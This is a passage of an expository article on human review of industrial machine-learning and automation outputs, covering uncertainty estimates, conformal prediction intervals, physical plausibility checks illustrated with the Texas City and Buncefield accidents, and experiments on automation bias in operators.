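Some outputs are too complex to summarise in one defect probability. *An Uncertainty-based Human-in-the-loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis*, by Treiss, Walk and Kühl of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes work with the Austrian toolmaker Ceratizit on images of used cutting tools. A neural network classifies every pixel as background or one of three kinds of wear: flank wear from friction, chipping, or a built-up edge, where metal from the workpiece sticks to the tool. The system must then check whether the whole map is good enough to use and, if it isn't, have an expert draw a new one.

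The researchers had 213 images labelled by Ceratizit's experts and used 152 for training, 10 for tuning and 51 for testing. Because a network's ordinary scores can be high even when the model is uncertain, they used a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The network processes each image 30 times, each time with a random half of the units in certain layers switched off. If the average probability of class *c* at a pixel is *p*_*c*, the uncertainty at that pixel is the entropy

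*H* = −Σ *p*_*c* log *p*_*c*

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. To measure the quality of a map, they used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where the prediction and the expert's label overlap, divided by the sum of their two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Class | Share of pixels | Dice coefficient | Correlation of uncertainty with Dice |
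|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.9% | 0.991 | −0.66 |
| Flank wear | 4.7% | 0.695 | −0.91 |
| Built-up edge | 0.9% | 0.596 | −0.93 |
| Chipping | 0.4% | 0.244 | −0.82 |

The network classified 97.7% of pixels correctly but was poor at finding chips, which cover very little of the image. The average uncertainty over the whole image was not a good guide to map quality. Averaging it separately over the pixels assigned to each kind of wear worked much better, and a linear regression on those three averages explained about 72% of the variation in map quality.

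To simulate review, Treiss and colleagues fitted the regression on 30 of the test images and used it to rank the other 21. Sending the worst-ranked images to an expert first raised average quality faster than sending images at random. They found the same advantage in a simulation with 200 images from a public collection of street scenes. This is encouraging evidence that uncertainty can direct a reviewer's attention, but 21 images is a small test, and the simulation gave every map from the expert a perfect score. The experts who labelled the data had discussed unclear cases with each other, so some images were hard for people too.

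### Checking one model against another

In a chip factory, the uncertain output is often a predicted measurement. Silicon wafers typically travel in lots of 25, and the plant measures only one or two per lot. A "virtual metrology" model uses sensor data from the production equipment to predict values such as film thickness for the rest. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) still lists scarce measurements and process drift among the main difficulties of virtual metrology. Plants want to use the predictions to adjust the settings for the next run. Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (2013) that adjusting from an unreliable prediction may be worse than having no prediction.

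The reliance index in that title comes from Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Reliance Level of a Virtual Metrology System*. Two different kinds of model, such as a neural network and a linear regression, learn from the same data and predict the same wafer. The system converts both predictions to standard deviations from the historical mean and places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each. The index is the area where the two curves overlap. If the predictions are *d* standard deviations apart,

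reliance index = 2Φ(−*d*/2)

where Φ(*z*) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *z*. The index is 1 when the predictions agree exactly and approaches 0 as they move apart.

A second index measures how far the wafer's sensor readings are from the historical ones, taking into account which readings normally rise and fall together. The two indices combine into a coloured light:

| | Familiar sensor readings | Unfamiliar sensor readings |
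|---|---|---|
| Models agree | Green: use the prediction | Blue: check the unusual readings |
| Models disagree | Yellow: the prediction may be wrong, or the comparison model may be | Red: do not rely on the prediction |

In their patent *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, Cheng, Chen and Su (2009) work through an example with 24 sensor variables. They trained the models on 100 wafers, adjusted them with one measured wafer from a new lot, and predicted the other 24. An error limit of 3% gave a reliance threshold of 0.567, meaning the two predictions may differ by up to about 1.1 standard deviations. The largest distance in the training data was about 5, and they set the similarity threshold at 15. The system gave 21 green lights, one blue and two red. For one of the red wafers, it also showed which sensor variable had deviated most, so an engineer would know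 where to start looking.

The plant did not measure those 24 wafers, so the example cannot show whether the two red predictions were wrong or the 21 green ones were right. Two models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If a contaminated gas changes the film without changing any sensor reading, both models will predict a normal wafer and the light will be green.

### Prediction intervals with a guarantee

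The reliance index is not the probability that a prediction is right. Conformal prediction comes closer to what a plant needs, because it puts an interval around each prediction that contains the true value at a chosen rate. It works with almost any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of *n* parts.
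2. Train the model *f* on the training set only.
3. For each calibration part, calculate the error *s*ᵢ = |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|.
4. Choose a tolerable miss rate *α*, such as 10%. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and let *q* be the *k*th smallest error.
5. For a new part, report the interval from *f*(*x*) − *q* to *f*(*x*) + *q*.

The guarantee is that

P(*f*(*x*) − *q* ≤ *y* ≤ *f*(*x*) + *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*

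Suppose a plant predicts the strength of moulded parts and has 99 calibration parts. With *α* at 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 megapascals and the model predicts 48, the interval runs from 46.5 to 49.5. A part that must reach 46 can go ahead. If the model predicts 47, the interval starts at 45.5, so the part should go to the laboratory. A stricter guarantee needs more calibration parts, at least 999 for a miss rate of 0.1%.

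The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration parts and the new part were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new part's error is then equally likely to hold any rank among all *n* + 1 errors, so it is among the *k* smallest with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no less than 1 − *α*. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces wide intervals. But a worn tool or a new resin breaks the assumption, because later parts then differ systematically from the calibration parts.

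For accept-or-reject decisions, the method returns a set of plausible labels, and the plant can send a part to a person when its set contains both "good" and "defective". But the guarantee is an average over all parts, so if 1% of parts are defective, a system that labels everything "good" is right 99% of the time and meets a 90% guarantee while missing every defect. To avoid this, the plant has to calibrate separately on defective parts, which is why the method of Han and colleagues needs at least 86 of them.

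An adaptive version drops the exchangeability assumption and corrects itself as results come in. After each part, it updates the miss rate it uses to set the next interval:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and *γ* sets the step size. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.05, one miss lowers *α*ₜ from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by half a percentage point, so nine hits cancel one miss. However much the data drift, the share of misses over 1,000 parts will be within about two percentage points of 10%.

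This guarantee applies only over the long run, so the intervals could still fail all Monday morning and be too wide all afternoon. The update also needs *e*ₜ, which requires the ground truth. The Uddeholm vacuum pump would suit this method well because the true pressure is known within 20 minutes. If laboratory results take five days, the intervals adjust to the process as it was five days earlier. If the plant measures only the parts it sends to review, the update leaves out any misses on the rest.

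### Retraining and intervals in a chemical plant

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal intervals on a drifting process at Merck. The plant makes three or four batches a week of a chemical for chip production, and the data cover about 1,200 batches over five years. During that time a supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30% of the batches. The model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), predicts a quality value from measurements of the raw materials and from conditions such as the season. Staff can use the prediction to choose a combination of material lots before production starts.

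The researchers compared each error with the control range, the distance between the plant's upper and lower control limits. They called an error "poor" if it exceeded half the range, because a batch predicted to be at the exact centre could then actually be outside the limits. They called an error "mediocre" if it was between a quarter and half of the range.

Without retraining, some errors exceeded twice the control range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only slightly. In a direct comparison, retraining every five batches removed about 80% of the out-of-range predictions, but the gains were smaller in the broader benchmark. After the supplier's move, retraining every five batches halved mediocre predictions and cut poor ones by 25–30%. Under gradual drift, poor predictions fell by 10–15%. Training on the latest 100 batches was enough. Searching for new model settings at each retraining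 reduced poor predictions further but took 40–60% more training time, and Gao and colleagues advise against it for routine updates.

They also prefer a fixed schedule to retraining triggered by a drift alarm, because they think the alarm comes only after predictions have gone wrong. Five batches take this plant about a week and a half, and each one adds a new measurement of the finished product. A wafer plant would have to pay for more measurements to do the same. In *An intelligent virtual metrology system with adaptive update for semiconductor manufacturing*, Kang and Kang (2017) explain that more frequent updates make the predictions more accurate but require more real measurements.

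Gao and colleagues computed the intervals with a variant called CV+, which reuses the training data through cross-validation and so needs no separate calibration set. Its proven guarantee is looser than the split method's: a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only about 80% coverage, though actual coverage is usually close to 90%. In their study, coverage fell below 90% when the model was not updated, and approached 90% again when it was retrained every five batches.

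The model's single best estimate identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the control limits, while treating a batch as suspect whenever its 90% interval crossed a limit identified over 80%. The detection rate alone is not enough to judge the intervals, because a wide enough interval would cross a limit on every batch and catch every bad one. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the control range, so any prediction in the outer half of the range would raise a warning. The study doesn't report how many sound batches raised a warning, which a plant would need to know to plan its reviews.

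Intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time missed nearly 20% of the bad batches because coverage was uneven. Coverage was above 90% for typical batches and below 90% near the upper control limit, where the model's errors were also largest. Gao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the recorded data omit some causes of extreme values. They point out that staff normally choose recipes predicted to land in the middle of the range, where the intervals are more reliable. The uneven coverage is therefore less of a concern for choosing recipes than for catching the unusual batches that a person most needs to see.

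### Confident mistakes

A prediction can be uncertain because the part is ambiguous, with features that good and defective parts share, or because it is novel, unlike anything in the training data. Most of the methods above handle only ambiguous parts well. A classifier's scores are often informative about these parts, but they can be extreme and wrong for novel ones.

Suppose scratches make a part look brighter, and a simple model learns to calculate the defect probability from brightness *b* as

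*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(60 − *b*))

Under the cost rule, parts with a brightness between about 53 and 62 go to a person. If a leaking pump smears oil on some parts and darkens them to 30, far below any brightness in the training set, the formula gives them a defect probability of about one in ten trillion. The line then accepts them all without review, so even a perfect reviewer could not catch the error.

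*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1993) identified unfamiliar inputs as an important source of error in industrial neural networks and proposed measuring novelty separately. In *Evaluating the reliability level of virtual metrology results for flexible process control* (2014), Kang, Kim and Cho trained a novelty detector on the same wafer sensor data as the prediction model. Predictions for wafers the detector rated as familiar were much more accurate than the others. Such a detector would easily find the oily parts, but it would also flag the first housings in a new colour, and the plant would then have to review thousands of good parts or switch the detector off.

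A novelty detector also cannot find a defect that looks familiar. If 25 cracked housings a day look just like ones with harmless mould marks, both the classifier and the detector will pass them, and these escapes will cost 12,500 euros a day. The tool-wear system has a similar limitation. Its regression uses only the uncertainty of pixels that the network has assigned to some kind of wear, so if the network classifies an entire chip as background, the uncertainty of those pixels does not affect the decision to call an expert.

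Retraining can preserve a model's confident mistakes if the new labels come only from reviewed parts. In *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022) used software to choose which images of logos printed on Philips shavers people should label. This reduces labelling work, and the models improved steadily as labels came in. The models were trained to recognise two kinds of printing fault, double and interrupted. If a plant chose images by uncertainty alone, people would never label a third kind that the model confidently passed, so each new version would pass it too. Rožanec and colleagues note that selection should also consider how typical the images are and how widely they are spread across the data. If the plant also added the results of random audits to the training set, the third fault could appear there,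 with a likelihood that depends on how many accepted shavers the plant examines.

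## What operators check that the model does not

An operator beside the line might notice an unfamiliar fault before any audit, such as by reading a second gauge or smelling hot oil. A common-sense check tests an output against such evidence or basic physics, without using the model.

The strongest of these checks rely on conservation, because material or energy that enters a machine must either leave it or stay inside. Suppose a dryer receives 100 kg of powder that is 10% water, and a model predicts that the powder now contains 2%. That would mean the dryer has removed about 8 kg of water. If its condenser has collected only 5 kg, the powder is still about 5% water, unless some of the vapour escaped.

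An operator can also check whether a value, or its rate of change, is physically possible. A 200 kg steel mould needs about eight minutes to cool by 100 °C if its cooling circuit removes 20 kilowatts of heat. A model that predicts the same drop within one minute must be wrong.

Operators can also compare readings from independent instruments. If a camera counts 24 bottles in a case but the case is one bottle's weight too light, either the camera or the scale is wrong, or a bottle is underfilled. The instruments have to be separate, because two displays that read from one sensor will agree even when the sensor is broken.

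Knowing what has just changed helps an operator choose between explanations. If a model predicts a bearing failure an hour after a technician remounted the vibration sensor, a loose sensor may be the more likely cause. Operators can also see, hear, smell or feel things that the plant has no sensor for. A machinist may hear a tool squeal, or feel a burr on a part that passed camera inspection.

These checks catch large errors better than they confirm that an output is right. A predicted moisture of 5% would agree with the dryer's water balance even if the true value were 4.5%, a difference that might be enough to spoil a batch.

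### When a check is worth making

Nobody has time to do this for every output. A check is most useful when past data are a poor guide to the present, when something already looks wrong, or when a mistake would be expensive. In practice, that means:

- during start-up, when temperatures, flows and levels pass through values that are rare in normal running
- after a changeover to another product
- when a new supplier's material arrives
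- after maintenance, which can leave a sensor loose, miscalibrated or wired to the wrong channel
- when a reading stays flat although the process should be moving it
- when two sources of information conflict
- before an action that is costly to reverse, such as scrapping a batch or shipping it

The accident record supports extra care during start-up. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an internal analysis of 15 years of operations at the oil company Amoco, which found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, puts the ratio at five. Both figures cover incidents from every cause, so they do not show how often a bad reading was the cause.

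### A mass balance for a tank

Suppose a model estimates the level of syrup in a tank from pump current and temperature, and a technician replaced the pump yesterday. The tank has a floor area *A* of 20 square metres. At 8:00 an operator measures the level with a dipstick and finds 2.0 metres. Flow meters show 30 cubic metres an hour entering and 12 leaving. After *t* hours the level should be

*h* = *h*₀ + (*Q*_in − *Q*_out) *t* / *A*

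where *h*₀ is the starting level and each *Q* is a flow. At 10:00 this gives 2.0 + 18 × 2 / 20 = 3.8 metres. The model predicts 2.3.

The 1.5-metre gap amounts to 30 cubic metres of syrup. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the two together could shift the expected level by at most 8 centimetres, so ordinary meter error cannot explain the gap. The model could be wrong, a flow meter could have failed, or syrup could be running out through an open drain. The operator cannot tell which from the arithmetic and has to take another dipstick reading or look at the floor.

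If the balance is right and the tank is 4.5 metres high, it will overflow in about 47 minutes. Stopping the inflow while someone checks would reduce production a little, but cleaning up a spill would cost much more.

A balance also becomes less accurate over time because small meter errors add up. After 24 hours, the same 2% errors could shift the expected level by a metre. The operator therefore needs to restart the calculation regularly from a direct measurement.

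### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Staff had reported that the gauge was inaccurate, but supervisors had put off the repair until after the start-up. The night crew filled the tower past the top of the gauge's range and stopped. At 9:51 a.m. the day crew began pumping in more liquid. The outlet valve to storage was shut because the control-room operator had understood that the heavy product should not go there.

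For the next three hours, the gauge showed the level falling slowly. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132 cubic metres an hour, which would raise the level in a tower of that width by nearly 12 metres an hour. The table compares the gauge readings with a simple balance that starts from the 2.7 metres shown at the restart and assumes a steady feed with nothing leaving. The last column gives the levels the CSB calculated after the accident.

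| Time | Gauge | Expected from the feed | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | 19 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | 26 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | 36 m | 43 m |

The balance underestimates the level, partly because the tower already held more than the gauge showed and partly because the liquid expanded as it warmed, but it is easily accurate enough to show that the gauge was wrong. Even an operator who believed the faulty flow meter, which showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, would have expected a level of about 16 metres at 11:16.

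At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, passed through relief valves into a vent stack and erupted from the stack. The vapour ignited six minutes later, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The CSB found several reasons why nobody had compared the flows with the level. The flows into and out of the unit appeared on different screens, and the control system did not calculate a balance. The start-up procedure did not require this calculation or explain how to do it. The operator knew that the outlet valve was shut, but had seen the level fall in earlier start-ups as the tower warmed and liquid filled the connected pipes and heat exchangers. The night crew had already filled that equipment, but the brief logbook entry did not make this clear. The operator was also running two other process units, and the crew was probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts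 for at least 29 days in a row.

Two other sources of evidence did not help the operators. The sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, had been too dirty to read for years. A separate high-level alarm stayed silent, and the operator took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. But the alarm should have sounded at a level equal to 78% on the gauge, and the gauge had shown more than that all morning, so at least one of them had to be faulty. The operators could not work this out because nobody had told them the alarm's set-point.

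### Buncefield

A stuck gauge played a similar part in the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, on 11 December 2005. A pipeline was filling Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres of petrol. At 3:05 a.m. the displayed level stopped rising, although the tank continued to fill. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, explains why no alarm sounded. Three alarms used the stuck gauge. A fourth used an independent switch that should also have closed the pipeline valves, but the switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Petrol was overflowing by 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people.

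The filling rate alone would have shown that the gauge was wrong. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), a trade-press summary of an earlier official report, gives the rate as 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tank took in about 9% of its capacity in the first hour after the gauge stuck, while the display did not move. Investigators calculated that the tank should have been full by 5:20.

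The supervisors in the control room could not easily have done this calculation, because no display showed the flow in that pipeline or even whether it was running. They could estimate the flow from how fast a tank filled, but only with a working gauge. A flat reading did not necessarily mean the gauge had failed, since road tankers sometimes drew fuel from a tank while the pipeline was filling it. The single gauge screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to know when to act.

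The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. This restored the reading but did not fix the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The supervisors also sometimes used a small alarm clock, which they had brought into the control room, to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock did not rely on the gauge, but they needed to know the flow rate to set it correctly. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

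Tanker drivers and members of the public eventually discovered the overflow when they saw a white cloud spreading from the tank. They alerted staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

Both accidents involved conventional gauges, alarms and displays, not machine learning, but a model that took its data from those gauges would have received the same false readings. Investigators had the advantage of hindsight, however. A balance would have contradicted the gauge in both cases, but two accidents cannot show how often such calculations would raise a false alarm during normal operation.

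### Checks that software can make

A computer could have made both comparisons continuously. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could sound an alarm when a tank's level did not match its filling data. After explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended that control systems show an overview of the whole process and, where appropriate, a mass balance. Texas City had neither in 2005, eight years after that recommendation.

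Engineers can write many common-sense checks as plausibility rules and add them to the rules that screen incoming data. For the syrup tank, a rule could sound an alarm if the predicted level differs from the balance by more than 20 centimetres, or if it stays constant for ten minutes while the inlet flow exceeds the outlet flow. Another could compare the camera's bottle count with the weight of the case. Rules can also use recent changes if someone records them in a form that software can read, so an open maintenance order on a sensor could send every prediction that uses it to a person. Software applies such rules every second without fatigue, whereas operators in laboratory experiments often check only some of the relevant instruments. A plant should therefore automate any check that it can state exactly.

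Choosing the tolerance is the difficult part. During start-up, pipes fill, liquids expand and levels swing, so a limit that suits normal running will often trigger false alarms. The main high-level alarm at Texas City sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. But operators routinely filled the tower past that point to keep the furnace from running dry, and the level had exceeded the alarm limit 65 times in the last 19 start-ups, so they learned nothing new from the alarm. A rule based on the flows would have been more informative because it would have compared the level with the level expected from the feed instead of with a fixed limit.

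Other checks are hard to automate because nobody has thought of the cause in advance. Control Engineering's *Trust and reliability are crucial for AI in industrial applications* describes a vision system that worked well on one production line but was much less accurate on a second, supposedly identical one. The operator on the second line was six inches taller and blocked more of the background light. Few engineers would have written a rule to account for the operator's height. The story is plausible, but it comes from the technology chief of a company that sells vision software, and the article gives no measurements.

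A drift alarm for brightness would not have identified the person standing at the line as the cause, but someone on the factory floor could test that idea by asking the person to step aside. Once engineers know the cause, they can shield the camera or add a rule about lighting, but that fix may not cover the next problem, such as a reflective jacket or a new skylight. Similarly, a plant can install gas detectors or microphones for the smells and noises it expects, but it must rely on people to notice the rest.

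### When operators overrule good advice

An operator who can overrule a model can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose an operator rejects 80% of a model's wrong recommendations and 5% of its correct ones, and always does the opposite of a rejected recommendation. If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the operator corrects 16 mistakes and introduces 49. If 20% are wrong, perhaps because the line is starting up on a new material, the same operator corrects 160 and introduces 40. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the operator does more good than harm only when more than about 6% of the recommendations are wrong.

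There is little field evidence on how operators perform in manufacturing plants. The closest large study comes from warehouses. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) examined packing at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers receive algorithm-generated instructions on which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time overall. They sometimes did so because they had better information and could see a solution that the algorithm had not found, and sometimes because they disliked complicated instructions.

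The researchers then built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would change and adjusted the instructions for those packages. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* reports that the share workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that engineers can learn from overrides. It is weaker evidence about factory operators, because choosing a bigger box is a low-stakes decision and the packer immediately sees whether the items fit.

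Other studies also find that overriding can do harm. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where letting merchants override demand forecasts had a negative effect on average. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports an experiment in which inspectors who saw no explanation of the AI's advice were over three times as likely to wrongly overrule it as those who saw one. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of office-based knowledge workers, found that the most experienced were best able to add to an algorithm's advice but tended to reject it, apparently because they felt more accountable for any bad consequences.

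People can also be good at finding a model's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. They considered the scores without following them blindly, and their judgement helped guard against the erroneous ones. The system was live, so the staff faced real consequences, but the researchers analysed past records and could not control which cases received a wrong score.

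Even an operator who recognises a mistake may act too late. *Shadow operator* (2023) tested two operators on a training simulator of an air-separation plant, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. The researchers programmed a control algorithm to make wrong decisions at set times during three changes of output, and the operators had to take over. The shortest delay was 114 seconds. Two people on a simulator cannot establish a typical reaction time, but a process that becomes dangerous within a minute needs an automatic shutdown.

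Operators often do not find out which of their overrides were right, which makes it harder for them to improve with practice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* discusses a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns whether the machine was right only after choosing to act. A maintenance technician is in much the same position, having to open the machine to find out whether a warning was right. A technician who distrusts the model and dismisses most of its warnings will therefore see little evidence that could change that opinion. In inspection, plants can partly address this problem by placing known bad parts, called seeded defects, in the normal flow.

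A plant can get more from its operators by asking them for information the model lacks. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), human adjustments can improve a forecast when the algorithm is deficient or the person has important knowledge that it lacks. The paper cites research on predicting surgery times, which recommends giving the algorithm a person's adjustment for private information instead of their complete forecast. The adjustment can help even if the person forecasts less accurately overall. On a production line, an operator who overrules a prediction could record the evidence for doing so, such as a shut valve, a remounted sensor or a smell of burning. If the same valve keeps appearing in the log, an engineer can add its position to the model's inputs or write a rule for it.

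## Why operators stop checking: evidence from process control

An operator has to notice that a model is wrong before overruling it or recording why. Psychologists have long studied why people who supervise automation miss its mistakes, often using simulated process plants.

Bainbridge (1983) wrote *Ironies of Automation* mostly with the process industries in mind. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks that are too hard to automate, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice both tasks depend on.

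Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. And it takes time to build up a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an operator who has to react quickly to a failure doesn't have that time.

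Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep their attention on the process, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Plants also often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

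Bainbridge's remedies include having operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator. Designers should also make automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a slow leak by opening a valve further can hide the leak until the valve is fully open. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work.

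The paper is an argument based on examples and earlier research, so it gives no estimate of how often supervision fails. Later experiments measured this for particular tasks.

### Complacency, bias and attention

A supervisor can make two kinds of mistake with an automated aid. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a technician does not inspect a worn bearing because the vibration model raised no alarm. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, such as replacing a good bearing when the fault is a loose coupling.

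Researchers used to study automation complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as a failure to monitor a system and bias as a faulty decision about its advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automation for their attention. If the automation has always been right, an operator loses little by attending to the other tasks instead. Similarly, someone who follows wrong advice may have paid too little attention to the contrary evidence to weigh it against the advice.

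The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals.

The right remedy for a plant depends on the explanation. If operators see the contrary evidence but give it too little weight, the plant could teach them how reliable each source is. If they never take it in, the plant has to reduce their other tasks or make the contradiction harder to overlook. To tell which is happening, researchers need to know what each operator looked at before deciding.

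### A simulated life-support system

AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, records this. The system automatically controls oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and the operator deals with faults:

1. A fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, and a master alarm lights up.
2. An automated aid displays a diagnosis.
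3. The operator can check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow readings and graphs of recent values. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears again after 10 seconds.
4. The operator sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and someone or something has to keep the affected gas within its limits in the meantime.
5. If the diagnosis was right, the alarm light turns green. If it was wrong, the light stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the system while looking for the real fault.

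The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears once or twice a minute, so checking a diagnosis competes with other work.

For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis. The most complex faults also require the operator to change something in the system and observe the effect. Each reading is hidden until the operator opens it, so researchers can measure checking directly by comparing the computer's log of opened readings with the list of readings needed. In many other settings, researchers can only infer complacency from a missed failure, although a careful person may miss one too.

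A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS in a series of experiments with engineering students. The students practised for several hours before the test. The researchers told them the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

### How many people followed a wrong diagnosis

Many of the students followed wrong advice anyway. The group published two studies in 2008, each with 24 recruits. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In the other, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed 23 participants and found that 74% did so. When checking earlier diagnoses, the 23 participants had opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

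Neither study included people who worked without an aid, so neither could show how many would have misdiagnosed the same fault on their own. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) added such a group. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14. The first group diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. The second group's aid provided a diagnosis, the third's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the operator had confirmed them.

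The test had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. The aids were available in the middle three and gave 18 correct diagnoses. The researchers then added one more fault, for which the aids gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis and automatic actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults diagnosed correctly in the first block, by hand | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
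| Faults diagnosed correctly in the middle blocks, when the aid was right | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Average time to identify a fault with the aid | – | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| People who misdiagnosed the added fault | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The aids clearly helped when they were right. On the added fault, where their advice was wrong, 13 of the 14 people without an aid found the correct answer, compared with 24 of the 42 who had one. The advice led many people to miss a fault they could probably have diagnosed alone.

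These figures also give a rough idea of when such an aid is worth having. People diagnosed about 92% of faults correctly by hand, about 100% with a correct aid and 57% with a wrong one. If the aid is wrong a share *q* of the time, overall accuracy with it is

100% × (1 − *q*) + 57% × *q*

which is above 92% as long as *q* is below about 19%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly and assumes that people would keep following wrong advice as often as they did the first time. In a plant, the aid may well fail on the unusual faults that do the most damage, and its error rate would then have to be much lower.

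The amount of automation made no clear difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis, although with groups of 14, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the group with automatic actions accepted diagnoses faster, and on the most complex faults they tended to skip the test actions needed to rule out other causes. The results also gave some support to Bainbridge's claim about manual skill. When everyone returned to manual control in the last block, the groups that had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level within its limits better than at the start, while the group with automatic actions did slightly worse. This loss appeared after only two hours and was limited to the task the aid had taken over, since their ability to diagnose faults had not declined.

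### Looking without taking it in

Surprisingly, the logs showed that only 7 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis, and those readings unambiguously contradicted it.

Participants who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit its diagnosis. Those who followed the diagnosis moved through the readings at their usual pace, which suggests that they had missed the contradiction rather than noticed it and trusted the aid over the readings.

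To test this, the group ran an experiment with 88 more students and stopped each student's simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published the results in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 paper presents them again as its second experiment.

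Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis, and the answers revealed three routes to the error:

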